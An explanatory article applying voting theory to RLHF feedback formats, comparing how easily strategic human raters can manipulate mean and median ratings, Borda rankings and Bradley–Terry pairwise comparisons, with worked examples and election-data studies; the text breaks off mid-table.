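# How easily strategic raters can manipulate numeric ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings

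## Feedback formats, aggregation rules and strategic raters

In the training and testing of AI systems, human feedback means the judgements that people, called raters, give on a system's outputs. Developers use it where no automatic check exists, such as for judging whether a bedtime story is good. The feedback format is the kind of answer raters may give, which is a score on a numeric scale, a choice of the better of two outputs, or a ranking of several. An aggregation rule then combines all the raters' reports into scores or a winner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reports to train a reward model to predict how good an answer is, then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

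The arrangement depends on raters reporting what they think. A strategic rater reports whatever brings the result closest to what she wants, which is sometimes a lie. Long before AI, the French Academy of Sciences tried a ranking rule proposed by its member Jean-Charles de Borda and abandoned it because voters could manipulate it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) records Borda's answer to the critics: "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

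### One prompt, three formats

Suppose three raters read three answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A is short and correct, B is correct but set inside a long joke, and C is muddled in places. Each rater honestly scores each answer from 1 to 7.

| Rater | A | B | C | Same opinions as a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A, C, B |
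| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | B, A, C |

The scores determine both the rankings and the pairwise comparisons. Each rater makes three comparisons, and across all nine, A beats B two times out of three, A beats C every time, and B beats C two times out of three. Nobody could work out from the rankings that rater 3 put five points between B and A while rater 1 put only one point between A and B.

For ratings, the usual rules are the mean and the median, the middle score once one has sorted them. For rankings, the Borda count gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it and adds the points up over raters. Comparisons usually go through the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as partly a matter of chance. Every answer has a hidden score r, and

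P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and a common convention is to make the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

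| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.67 | 5.33 | 2.67 | B |
| Median rating | 6 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Borda count | 5 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | A |

B wins under the mean and A wins under the median, even though the format and the nine ratings are the same. Rater 3's low score pulls A's mean down a long way, but A's median would be 6 whether that rater gave it a 2 or a 5.

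The same rule can also work with several formats. The Borda count gives the same result whether one adds up points from the rankings or counts each answer's wins in the nine comparisons. OpenAI did something similar when training its InstructGPT models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, before training the reward model. Labelers also scored answers from 1 to 7 for evaluation. Whether rankings are easier to manipulate than ratings therefore depends on which rule is applied to each.

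### Noise, sabotage and strategy

Honest raters often disagree. Labelers for the InstructGPT paper agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure was 72% for the training data, and the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time on the items they checked. Some of this disagreement is taste and some is error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) models the errors by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

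Combining more labels reduces the effect of noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers' own judgements from 72% to 77%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the underlying assumption that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so enough labels will bring the aggregate close to it.

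A strategic rater wants a system that suits her own preferences, whereas a saboteur wants the result to be bad. Researchers who study sabotage assume that an adversary has corrupted some fraction of the data, and look for training methods that tolerate the damage. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model strategic raters by giving each one a private reward function, a formula for how much she values each thing the system might do. She may answer the comparisons as if she had a different function, and she gains if this makes the finished system score higher on her private one.

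In this model, a rater lies by switching the whole function her labels are based on before she gives any label. Lying is defined this way because choices in the model are partly random, so even an honest rater will sometimes mark the answer she likes less. If the definition also covered changing labels afterwards, a rater who corrected her own slip would count as a manipulator.

A mistake, an act of sabotage and a strategic lie can each appear in the data as a single reversed comparison. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a lie that all supporters of one option tell in the same direction. No aggregation rule will make a saboteur honest, but a strategic rater will answer truthfully when doing so best serves her interests.

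Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is a strict standard. Grossi notes that it assumes the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot, which is plausible in a small committee or where good opinion polls exist, but unrealistic elsewhere. He defends this assumption as the cautious one when nobody can say how much a manipulator knows.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

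In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that a rule for picking a single winner from rankings, without using chance, is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed rater's favourite always wins. The result holds when there are at least three options, each option wins under some set of rankings, and raters may hold any order of preference.

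Grossi retells a small example with three voters and a rule that elects the option with the most first places, breaking ties alphabetically. One voter ranks *a* first, another ranks *b* first, and the third ranks *c* above *b* above *a*. If everyone votes honestly, the three options tie and *a* wins, which is the third voter's worst result. If she ranks *b* first instead, *b* wins.

The proof in Grossi's notes uses blocking groups. A group blocks if, for any options x and y, y cannot win whenever all its members rank x above y. Under a strategyproof rule, the group of all raters blocks, and for any split of the raters into two groups, exactly one of them blocks. The main step shows that the overlap of two blocking groups also blocks. If it did not, the raters outside the overlap would block. There are rankings, with x, y and z on top for everybody, in which one group agrees on x above y,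 the other agrees on y above z, and the raters outside the overlap agree on z above x. Each of the three options then has a group blocking it, so no option can win. But the rule must produce a winner, so the overlap must block. Since the number of raters is finite, taking overlaps repeatedly ends with a group of one, and that rater is the dictator.

Replacing rankings with richer reports, such as numeric scores, does not avoid the result. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard proved it for game forms, which cover any procedure without chance where each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. The action can be a ranking, a row of numbers, a set of thumbs-up marks or an essay. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, then for some preferences at least one rater has no dominant strategy, meaning no action that serves her at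 least as well as any other whatever everybody else does.

Using numeric scores instead of rankings does not prevent manipulation. Suppose a rating system offered every rater a set of scores that was always best for each order of preference. A clerk could then collect plain rankings, look up the best scores for each and enter them. Raters would have no reason to lie to the clerk, so the clerk and the rating system together would make a strategyproof rule for rankings, and any such rule is a dictatorship. Vlek's lecture slides *Allan Gibbard* (2009) present Gibbard's own proof, which links preferences to dominant strategies in the same way.

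Suppose raters score options from 1 to 7 and the option with the highest mean wins. A rater who prefers A to B to C should give A a 7 and C a 1, but her best score for B depends on how she expects the others to rate. If A and B are nearly tied for first, she should give B a 1. If A has no chance and C might beat B, she should give B a 7.

Vlek also points out that a game form does not specify which action is honest. This hardly matters for rankings, because each strict order of preference has exactly one honest ranking, but the same opinion can have more than one honest rating. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) observes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. Similarly, if a rater gives a 7 to an answer they quite like, nobody can tell from the number alone whether they are exaggerating or being generous.

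The theorem shows that a rater can gain by lying in some situations, but not how often these situations arise or how much the rater would gain. It does not cover rules that use chance, which Gibbard (1977) treated separately in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*.

### Why two options are different

The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible outcomes, and majority vote is then strategyproof. A rater who prefers A gains nothing by voting for B, because that vote can only help B. Grossi also proves that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority vote is the only strategyproof rule that always produces one winner and treats all voters alike and both options alike.

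Averaging scores can be manipulated even when there are only two options. With C removed from the example, B wins by 16 points to 14, although two of the three raters prefer A. Rater 1, whose honest scores are 6 for A and 5 for B, can report 7 and 1 instead, and A then wins by 15 to 12. Each rater's best report is always 7 for their favourite and 1 for the other, whatever the others report, but it is usually dishonest. If all three raters report this way, A wins by 15 to 9, and averaging gives the same result as a majority vote.

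Medians are harder to move, but a rater can still move them. Suppose two raters give A a 2 and a 7, and both give B a 6. If a third rater gives her honest scores of 5 for A and 4 for B, B wins by a median of 6 to 5. If she raises her score for A to 7, A wins by 7 to 6.

For a single choice between two answers, asking raters which is better and counting the votes removes the incentive to lie. The question format prevents raters from exaggerating how much they prefer an answer, and the vote count gives every rater the same weight.

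This exception is narrow because it depends on how many outcomes are possible overall, and a reward model has to score every answer the system might give, even though it learns from two at a time. When a rule pools comparisons, raters again have an incentive to lie. Rater 3 prefers B to A to C. If she wants B to finish above A, she can falsely report that C beats A, which cuts A's lead over B in total wins from two to one even though B is not in that comparison. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF methods implicitly aggregate preferences by the Borda count, which can give annotators this kind of reason to misreport.

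### Why RLHF came to use comparisons

The researchers who brought comparisons into RLHF had other reasons. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on simulated robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, though neither was consistently better on Atari games. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) had already reported, from experiments on a variety of tasks, that numeric scores often have significantly more noise per answer than comparisons. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason, that different experts score similar outputs inconsistently.

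All of these arguments are about noise. The researchers mostly had hired raters in mind. Those who worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* earned an hourly wage, which gave them no stake in which summary won.

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone still trains on pairwise preferences, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The interfaces vary more. Some products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while others use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Scoring has also regained ground through rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which someone grades an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preference as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks without a checkable result. Converting ratings into comparisons loses information.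 According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness although one is better, and comparisons derived from such scores gave comparatively weak Bradley–Terry models.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, combines pairwise comparison with numeric rating. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and chose a number from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Raters can exaggerate on this scale, which they can't do when they only pick the better answer. Honest annotators may also use the scale differently. One vendor's annotators mostly gave scores around −2 or 2, while the other vendor's scores clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training or easier prompts caused the difference.

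Their aggregation rule keeps the three annotations that agree most, averages them and rounds the result. If one annotator gives a 3 and the other four mildly prefer the other answer, the rule drops the 3, so that annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. But the researchers also discard the whole item if any annotator marks "neither response is valid", or if the three remaining scores lie more than two points apart. They meant these filters as quality control, though a strategic annotator could use them to delete a comparison she had no hope of winning.

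## One strategic rater under three formats

Suppose five raters score four answers, A to D, from 1 to 7. R1 to R4 score honestly. The fifth rater, M, likes A best and will misreport if that makes A win. The last row gives her honest scores, and each rater's ranking follows from the scores.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | B, A, C, D |
| R2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | B, A, C, D |
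| R3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | B, D, A, C |
| R4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| M | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C, D |

If M is honest, B wins under all six of the rules below. Under four of them she can make A win by lying.

| Aggregation rule | M honest | M lying |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | B, 5.4 to 4.8 | A, 5.0 to 4.6 |
| Mean of normalised ratings | B, 6.16 to 5.38 | A, 5.38 to 5.20 |
| Median rating | B, 6 to 5 | B, 6 to 5 |
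| Borda count | B, 12 to 11 | A, 11 to 10 |
| Wins over all pairwise comparisons | B, 12 to 11 | A, 11 to 10 |
| Vote between A and B alone | B, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 |

### Exaggerating a score

The other four raters give B 22 points in total and A 18, so A wins if M scores it more than 4 points above B. Her honest scores put A only 1 point ahead. Raising A to 7 isn't enough, because B would still lead by 27 to 25, so she has to lower B. If she gives A a 7 and B a 1, A wins by 25 to 23, or a mean of 5.0 to 4.6.

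A milder lie would also work. With scores of 7, 2, 1 and 1, A wins by 25 to 24. These scores could pass as honest because they never place an answer above one that M likes more.

The same lie would work if the raters scored only A and B. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) gives a more extreme case with two candidates and a scale from 0 to 99. Of 99 voters, 98 rate A one point above B, and the last gives A a 0 and B a 99, so B wins by one point in total.

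Normalised ratings prevent raters from gaining influence just by using more of the scale. The rule stretches each rater's scores so that the lowest becomes 1 and the highest becomes 7. M's honest scores become 7, 5.8, 2.2 and 1, and B wins. But M can still make A win by moving B to the bottom of her list and reporting 7, 1, 2 and 1, which stretching leaves unchanged. With only two answers, normalising would remove the incentive to lie, because every rater with a preference would count as a 7 for one answer and a 1 for the other, as in a majority vote.

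M's honest scores already put A above its median and B below its median, so pushing them further apart changes neither median. No other report from M could change the result either, because the other four scores fix B's median at 6 and keep A's at 5 or below. R4 also prefers A, but A would still not win if both of them lied.

Unlike M, some raters can change a median. Darlington simulated 99 voters spread along a left–right scale, of whom 59 preferred A and 40 preferred B. Of those 40, 10 were in M's position and could not change either median. Another 15 could lower A's median, and the remaining 15 could raise B's, but none could do both. Strategic voting by six of the 40 was enough to make B win under both the mean and the median.

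*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proves that this partial protection is the most possible under rules that compute each item's final grade from its own scores. Under any such rule, a rater can sometimes improve her favourite's position by lying. Under the median, a rater who can lower the leading item's grade cannot also raise her favourite's, whereas the mean usually lets her do both.

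### Burying B in a ranking

In a ranking, A is already first on M's list, so she can only help A by moving B down. This is called burying. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, describe a recipe from earlier research that works as follows for M:

1. Add up the Borda points from the other raters. A has 8, B has 10, C has 4 and D has 2.
2. Put the favourite first. A gets 3 more points and reaches 11.
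3. List the rest in reverse order of their points, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest. This gives D, then C, then B.

B stays on 10 and A wins. For a lone rater, this recipe finds a winning lie whenever one exists. M can also report A, C, D, B, which keeps her honest order of C above D, and A again wins by 11 to 10. Moving B down only one place, to A, C, B, D, gives an 11–11 tie. Adding two honest copies of M's ranking would also make A win. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* that with four options, no lie under the Borda count is worth more than two extra honest copies.

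When M buries B in a ranking, the points B loses must go to C and D. With ratings, she can lower B without raising anything else. This difference matters when everyone lies. Suppose each rater ranks their favourite first and its main rival, A or B, last, leaving C and D in their honest order. B and C then tie on 9 points, although no rater ranks C first. If all five instead rate their favourite 7 and the rival 1, and score C and D honestly, B wins with 23 points to A's 17 and C's 14.

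Two raters who lie together may do best by telling different lies. In an example from Davies and colleagues, two honest voters both put candidate 4 last, which leaves the four candidates on 3, 4, 5 and 0 points. Two manipulators can make candidate 4 win by voting 4, 2, 1, 3 and 4, 1, 3, 2, because this ties all four candidates on 6 points and the example breaks ties in the manipulators' favour. Applying the recipe to one manipulator at a time would require three manipulators to get the same result. Davies and colleagues prove that finding the best plan for two manipulators is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. But their best approximate method found an optimal plan in about 99% of the random elections where they could check the answer.

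### Flipping comparisons

With four answers there are six pairs. M's honest answer on A against B already favours A, so her useful lies are about other pairs. If she says that C and D both beat B, B's wins across all raters fall from 12 to 10, while A stays at 11. If she lies about only one of those two pairs, A and B tie at 11.

Splitting her false ranking A, C, D, B into pairs gives exactly these answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this step as common in RLHF.

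Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons doesn't help either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank items in the same order as the Borda count. When M answers honestly, the fitted scores are 1.29 for B and 1.00 for A. After her two flips, they are 0.59 for B and 0.84 for A. The estimated chance that B beats A falls from 57% to 44%, although every rater still gives the same answer about A and B.

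If the raters compare only A and B, M can do nothing, because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof.

She would also fail if all the comparisons were kept but the rule chose the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Without M's votes, B leads A and C by 3 to 1 and D by 4 to 0, so no report from M can overturn any of these majorities. Her lie worked because, under the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model, a loss to C or D counts against B in its contest with A. A Condorcet rule isn't strategyproof in general, and it needs a fallback when no answer beats all the others.

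Burying can also help the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five put blue first. If two of blue's supporters moved red to last place, blue would win by 6 to 5. M's lie, by contrast, defeats an answer that three of the five raters prefer to A.

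### The exaggeration ratio

The exaggeration ratio is the largest gap a rater can report between two items, divided by the gap she would report honestly. If a rating scale has width w and the honest gap is d, the ratio is w/d. M's scale runs from 1 to 7, so w is 6. Her honest gap between A and B is 1, so she can report a gap six times as large.

In a ranking, the gap between two items is how many places apart they are. With m items, the largest possible gap is m − 1. Items next to each other in the honest ranking have a gap of 1, so the ratio is at most m − 1, which is 3 for M. In a single comparison, she can only say which answer is better, so the largest gap she can report is the one she reports honestly, and the ratio is 1.

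Rankings have a cap because neighbours must differ by a full place, however little a rater prefers one to the other. Even an honest ranking therefore enlarges a slight preference. A rating scale lets her express a slight preference accurately, which leaves more room for exaggeration. If the scale allowed decimals and she honestly gave A 6 and B 5.9, the ratio would be 60, and it would grow without limit as the honest gap shrank.

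Whole-number scales do cap exaggeration, because the smallest gap is 1. The cap is 6 on M's scale and 99 on Darlington's. The labelers for InstructGPT ranked up to nine answers, which gives a cap of 8, so a long ranking can allow more exaggeration than a short scale. Normalising lowers M's ratio only from 6 to 5, because it widens her honest gap from 1 to 1.2.

A higher ratio doesn't always make a lie more effective, because the format also changes the lead that the liar has to overcome. M can shift the margin between A and B by 5 points by exaggerating her scores, which is more than B's honest lead of 3. Burying B in her ranking shifts the margin by only 2 points, but B's lead in the Borda count is just 1.

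Adding one more honest rater can make either format harder to manipulate. M's false ranking then produces only a 13–13 tie, whether the newcomer judges the answers as R1 does or as R2 does, because R1 and R2 rank them the same way. With ratings, the result depends on the newcomer's scores. If they match R1's, which put B one point above A, M's false scores still make A win by 30 to 29. If they match R2's, which put B three points above A, B wins by 30 to 29. Ratings let M exaggerate more than rankings do, but they also let an honest rater who strongly prefers B offset more of that exaggeration.

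### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that M knows the other raters' reports, that the rule picks the top answer outright, and that every rater sees every item.

Davies and colleagues likewise assume that manipulators know everyone else's scores. A manipulator who guesses them wrong can get a worse result than she would by being honest. Suppose two of the other raters had ranked the answers B, C, A, D, one had ranked them C, B, A, D and one A, C, B, D. If M were honest, B would win with 11 points to C's 10. If she buried B by reporting A, C, D, B, C would win with 11, and she would get her third choice instead of her second.

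*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that developers might reduce the incentive to lie by hiding the other raters' reports or the aggregation rule, but adds that they often cannot guarantee that raters don't know these things. Hiding the reports wouldn't help when two answers compete on mean rating, because a rater does best by giving the preferred answer a 7 and the other a 1, whatever the other raters report.

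If the rule chose the winning answer by lottery, with better odds for higher scores, M's lie would shift the odds instead of deciding the winner. In other cases the score itself is the outcome. The same paper gives the example of an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it a 6. Reporting 0 lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to 3, but leaves the median at 6. When scores are combined by the median, a rater who only wants the final score to be as close as possible to her own never gains by lying. M, however, cares which answer finishes first.

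The assumption that every rater sees every item is often false in RLHF. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes data in which each pair goes to one randomly chosen annotator. If the six pairs in the example were assigned this way, M would have a 64% chance of receiving neither B–C nor B–D, the two pairs she lies about. But if she did receive one of them, hers would be the only answer for that pair, so a single lie would change one of B's three comparisons instead of one of fifteen.

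Raters who can choose which pairs to answer may not need to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can influence results through the comparisons they provide. If M answered honestly but skipped B–C and B–D, B would have two fewer wins and A would lead 11 to 10 in a raw count of wins, the same result as when she lied. A Bradley–Terry fit would still put B ahead, because it takes into account that B won 10 of its 13 comparisons and A won 11 of its 15.

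Random assignment also protects B less as developers collect more labels. If they collect many on each pair and draw a rater at random each time, M will supply about a fifth of the answers on B–C and B–D, just as she did when every rater judged every pair. If everyone answers honestly, raters prefer B in 80% of its comparisons and A in 73%. If M flips her answers whenever she receives those two pairs, B's share falls to 67% and A wins.

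## How often and how much a lie pays in tests of voting rules

M's lies worked because the other four raters happened to leave A and B close together. Researchers test how often real opinions allow this by taking preferences that people reported for some other purpose, applying many aggregation rules to them, and checking whether a lie could have changed each result. Most of these tests cover lies by groups, because one voter among a thousand rarely changes the result. An election is open to coalitional manipulation if the voters who prefer some losing candidate to the winner could make that candidate win by changing their ballots together.

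### German politicians, three at a time

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) used the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians on a numeric scale. From 610 surveys conducted between 1977 and 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents, they turned every set of three politicians in each survey into an election, for a total of 126,637 elections. They treated the ratings as honest because respondents had nothing obvious to gain by misreporting.

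For each rule, they calculated how often no group could gain by lying. They also calculated how often honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating, which they used as a measure of welfare.

| Rule | Ballot | No group can gain by lying | Honest voting elects the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting, raw ratings | Ratings | 18% | 100% |
| Borda count | Ranking | 62% | 95.4% |
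| Normalised ratings | Ratings | 70% | 95.5% |
| Approval voting | Yes or no for each | 72% | 95.4% |
| Plurality | First choice | 77% | 90.3% |
| Minimax | Ranking | 85% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | Ranking | 98% | 94.5% |

In approval voting, the candidate with the most approvals wins. The researchers assumed that an honest voter approves every candidate she likes at least as much as she likes the candidates on average. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice.

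Range voting scores 100% for welfare by definition, because the same ratings determine both the winner and the best candidate. This is also the least reliable figure in the table, since it assumes honest voting, and some group had a reason to lie in 82% of the elections under range voting.

A short calculation shows why raw ratings do so badly. Suppose a share s of the voters prefer a challenger X to the winner W, and everyone else puts W above X by an average of g, measured as a fraction of the scale's width. If the challenger's supporters all give X the top score and W the bottom score, X overtakes W whenever

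s > (1 − s) × g

If the 40% of voters who back X give X the top score and W the bottom score, W can still win only if the other 60% honestly rate W above X by an average of at least two thirds of the scale. Many people who prefer W will have rated it only a point or two higher than X.

Normalising cuts the share of elections open to manipulation from 82% to 30%. It does this by stretching the honest ballots on the other side, which makes g larger. It doesn't restrain the liars, because they already use both ends of the scale. The remaining 30% comes from voters who can still do what M did under this rule, by moving a candidate from the middle of their list to one end. The drawback of normalising is that the candidate with the highest raw total then loses 4.5% of the time.

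Changing the voting rule helps about as much as normalising the ratings. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested a version of range voting that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise adds up the ratings. This raised the share of safe elections from 18% to 71% with raw ratings, and the share reached 81% when the ratings were also normalised.

They also proved that, for almost all well-known rules, adding this first step never makes an election manipulable if it wasn't already. The proof applies to any rule under which a majority acting together can elect whomever it likes. Suppose A wins an election under such a rule and nobody can manipulate the result. Then no majority prefers another candidate to A, because that majority could have elected that candidate. So no other candidate is a Condorcet winner, and A still wins after the step is added. Voters who prefer a rival B to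 A cannot make B a Condorcet winner by lying, because they already rank B above A. Their lie could therefore succeed only under the original rule, which we assumed they cannot manipulate in this election.

In the study, the share of safe elections ran from 18% to 90% among rules that use rating ballots and from 55% to 98% among rules that use rankings. The choice of rule therefore mattered much more than the choice between ratings and rankings, although the best results came from rankings.

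### Why instant runoff is hard to manipulate

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) uses an example to show how instant runoff differs. Three candidates stand, one each on the right, the centre-left and the left.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49% | Right, Centre-left, Left |
| 24% | Centre-left, Right, Left |
| 24% | Centre-left, Left, Right |
| 3% | Left, Centre-left, Right |

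Under the Borda count, Centre-left wins with 148 points per hundred voters to Right's 122. If the first group falsely ranks Centre-left last, Centre-left drops to 99 and Right wins. Minimax can be manipulated in the same way.

Under instant runoff, Left is eliminated first and Centre-left beats Right by 51 to 49. Right's supporters can't change this by burying Centre-left, because a ballot's lower places aren't counted while its first choice is still in the race. They could eliminate Centre-left only by ranking Left first on some ballots, which would take votes away from Right.

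### How far to trust the percentages

The 126,637 elections are not all independent, since one survey could supply up to 1,330 of them from the same respondents. But 847 elections built on the American National Election Studies gave very similar results. The American and German resistance scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the 54 rules in the study.

A more serious limit is that the measure records only whether a successful lie exists. An election counts as manipulable even if hundreds of people would have to coordinate, or if the other side could easily block them. Green-Armytage and colleagues list possible refinements, such as weighting each case by the size of the group it needs or by the risk that the plan backfires. They chose the simple count because it needs no further assumptions and was already the most common measure.

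### Netflix ratings and American elections

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses two collections of data, with three to eleven candidates per election. One has 2,243 sets of Netflix films, each with at least 1,000 users who rated every film in the set from one to five stars. The other has 162 American instant-runoff elections, collected by FairVote, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. Durand's earlier simulations on the same data covered rating rules as well as ranking rules.

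Range voting and approval voting were among the four most manipulable rules in both collections. They were manipulable in more than 59% of the FairVote elections and more than 93% of the Netflix sets, and no Condorcet rule could exceed either figure. A Condorcet rule cannot be manipulated in an election where one candidate is so strong that, for any two rivals, more than half the voters prefer that candidate to both. Such a candidate existed in 41% of the FairVote elections and 7% of the Netflix sets.

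The Borda count and majority judgment, a rule that compares median grades, were more manipulable than plurality but did not exceed the ceiling in both collections. Instant runoff and closely related rules were the least manipulable, and on the Netflix data instant runoff stayed below 12% for every number of films.

A group has much more influence over a median than a single rater does, which is why the result for medians differs from the five-rater example, where M could not move either median. If 40 voters out of 100 give W the lowest grade, its median becomes roughly the tenth-lowest grade from the other 60. The same 40 voters can also raise X's median to roughly the tenth-highest grade the others gave it.

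With eleven films, a group could try to make any of the ten losers win. On average, groups could succeed with about eight of them under the Borda count or majority judgment, almost all of them under range voting and approval voting, and only about 0.3 of them under instant runoff.

### Simple lies are usually enough

The simulations also included a lie that needs no calculation. In a ranking, each member of the group puts the challenger first and the current winner last, and keeps the rest in her honest order. In a rating, she gives the challenger the top score and every other candidate the bottom score.

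For range voting, no lie could work better than the simple one, because no other ballot does more to help the challenger past its rivals. For the Borda count, the simple lie worked in as many elections as the best lies the program could find, in both collections. A Borda coalition in these elections would therefore not have needed the best plan, which may be NP-hard to find in the worst case. In more than three quarters of the few FairVote elections where a group could manipulate instant runoff, neither the simple lie nor any single ballot cast by the whole group was enough, and the members had to divide different false ballots among themselves.

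Another measure, the power index, compares the influence of strategic and honest voters. It divides the number of voters who don't favour the challenger by the smallest number of strategic voters who could make the challenger win. If 600 voters prefer the current winner and 200 strategic voters could overturn the result, the index is 3, so each strategic voter has about as much influence as three honest ones. The average index was between 1.00 and 1.15 for instant runoff and its relatives, and higher for every other rule. The highest was 5.93, on the Netflix data, for a rule that holds a majority vote between the two candidates with the highest total ratings.

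Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, had already found the Borda count, range voting and approval voting particularly manipulable in a wide range of simulated and real elections. He also proved that, under an assumption that holds whenever voters' preferences are statistically independent, every voting system has a counterpart that uses only rankings, shares certain properties with it and is no more manipulable. Someone looking for the least manipulable reasonable rule can therefore ignore ratings. Still, not every ranking rule resists manipulation better than every rating rule, as the German results for the Borda count show.

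### Why the two studies disagree about the Borda count

The Borda count was more manipulable than normalised ratings and approval voting in the German surveys, but less manipulable than range voting and approval voting in the Netflix and FairVote data. Several differences between the studies may explain the conflicting results.

The FairVote ballots contained rankings but no ratings, so the simulation created ratings by giving each candidate Borda-style points and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. For a voter who ranked every candidate, the honest rating ballot was a Borda ballot on a different scale. A dishonest voter could submit any false Borda ballot as ratings, as well as many ballots that the Borda count doesn't allow. If every ballot had been complete, range voting would therefore have been manipulable wherever the Borda count was. Many voters ranked only a few candidates, so the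 match isn't exact, but this comparison gave ratings little chance of resisting manipulation better than the Borda count.

In the Netflix test, range voting used raw star ratings. Its poor result agrees with the 18% for raw ratings in Germany and doesn't contradict the 70% for normalised ones. Approval voting also differed between the two studies. On Netflix, an honest user approved every film she gave three stars or more, so someone who liked all the films approved all of them and had no influence on which one won. In the German study, voters approved candidates by comparing them with their own average, so an honest ballot nearly always favoured some candidates over others.

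The two studies also treated ties differently. If a Netflix user gave two films four stars each, the simulation added a tiny random adjustment to break the tie and treated her as preferring one of them. She could then join a group that lied to help that film. Because her honest ratings of the two films were almost identical, her exaggeration ratio was enormous on a rating scale but capped in a ranking. The simulation treated candidates whom FairVote voters had left unranked the same way. Green-Armytage and colleagues counted only voters who actually preferred the challenger, which left out anyone who had rated the two equally.

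Finally, the German elections had three candidates, and the others had up to eleven.

### How the number of candidates matters

Durand uses a simple model to study how extra candidates affect ranking rules. Each voter holds one particular ranking with probability θ, and otherwise a ranking chosen completely at random. He proves that each rule he considers has a threshold for θ. As the number of voters grows, the chance that some group can manipulate the election approaches 100% if θ is below the threshold and zero if it is above, so rules with lower thresholds are safer.

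The threshold for the Borda count follows from adding up points. Let m be the number of candidates, and call the first two in the shared ranking 1 and 2. Candidate 1 wins if everyone is honest, and candidate 2 is the easiest challenger to help.

1. Half the random voters prefer 2 to 1. If they put 2 first and 1 last, each gives 2 a lead of m − 1 points.
2. The other half of the random voters prefer 1 to 2, by an average of (m + 1)/3 places.
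3. Each voter with the shared ranking gives 1 a lead of one point.

Candidate 2 overtakes candidate 1 when

(1 − θ)/2 × (m − 1) > (1 − θ)/2 × (m + 1)/3 + θ

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1). With three candidates the threshold is 1/4, and it gets closer to 1 as more candidates enter.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
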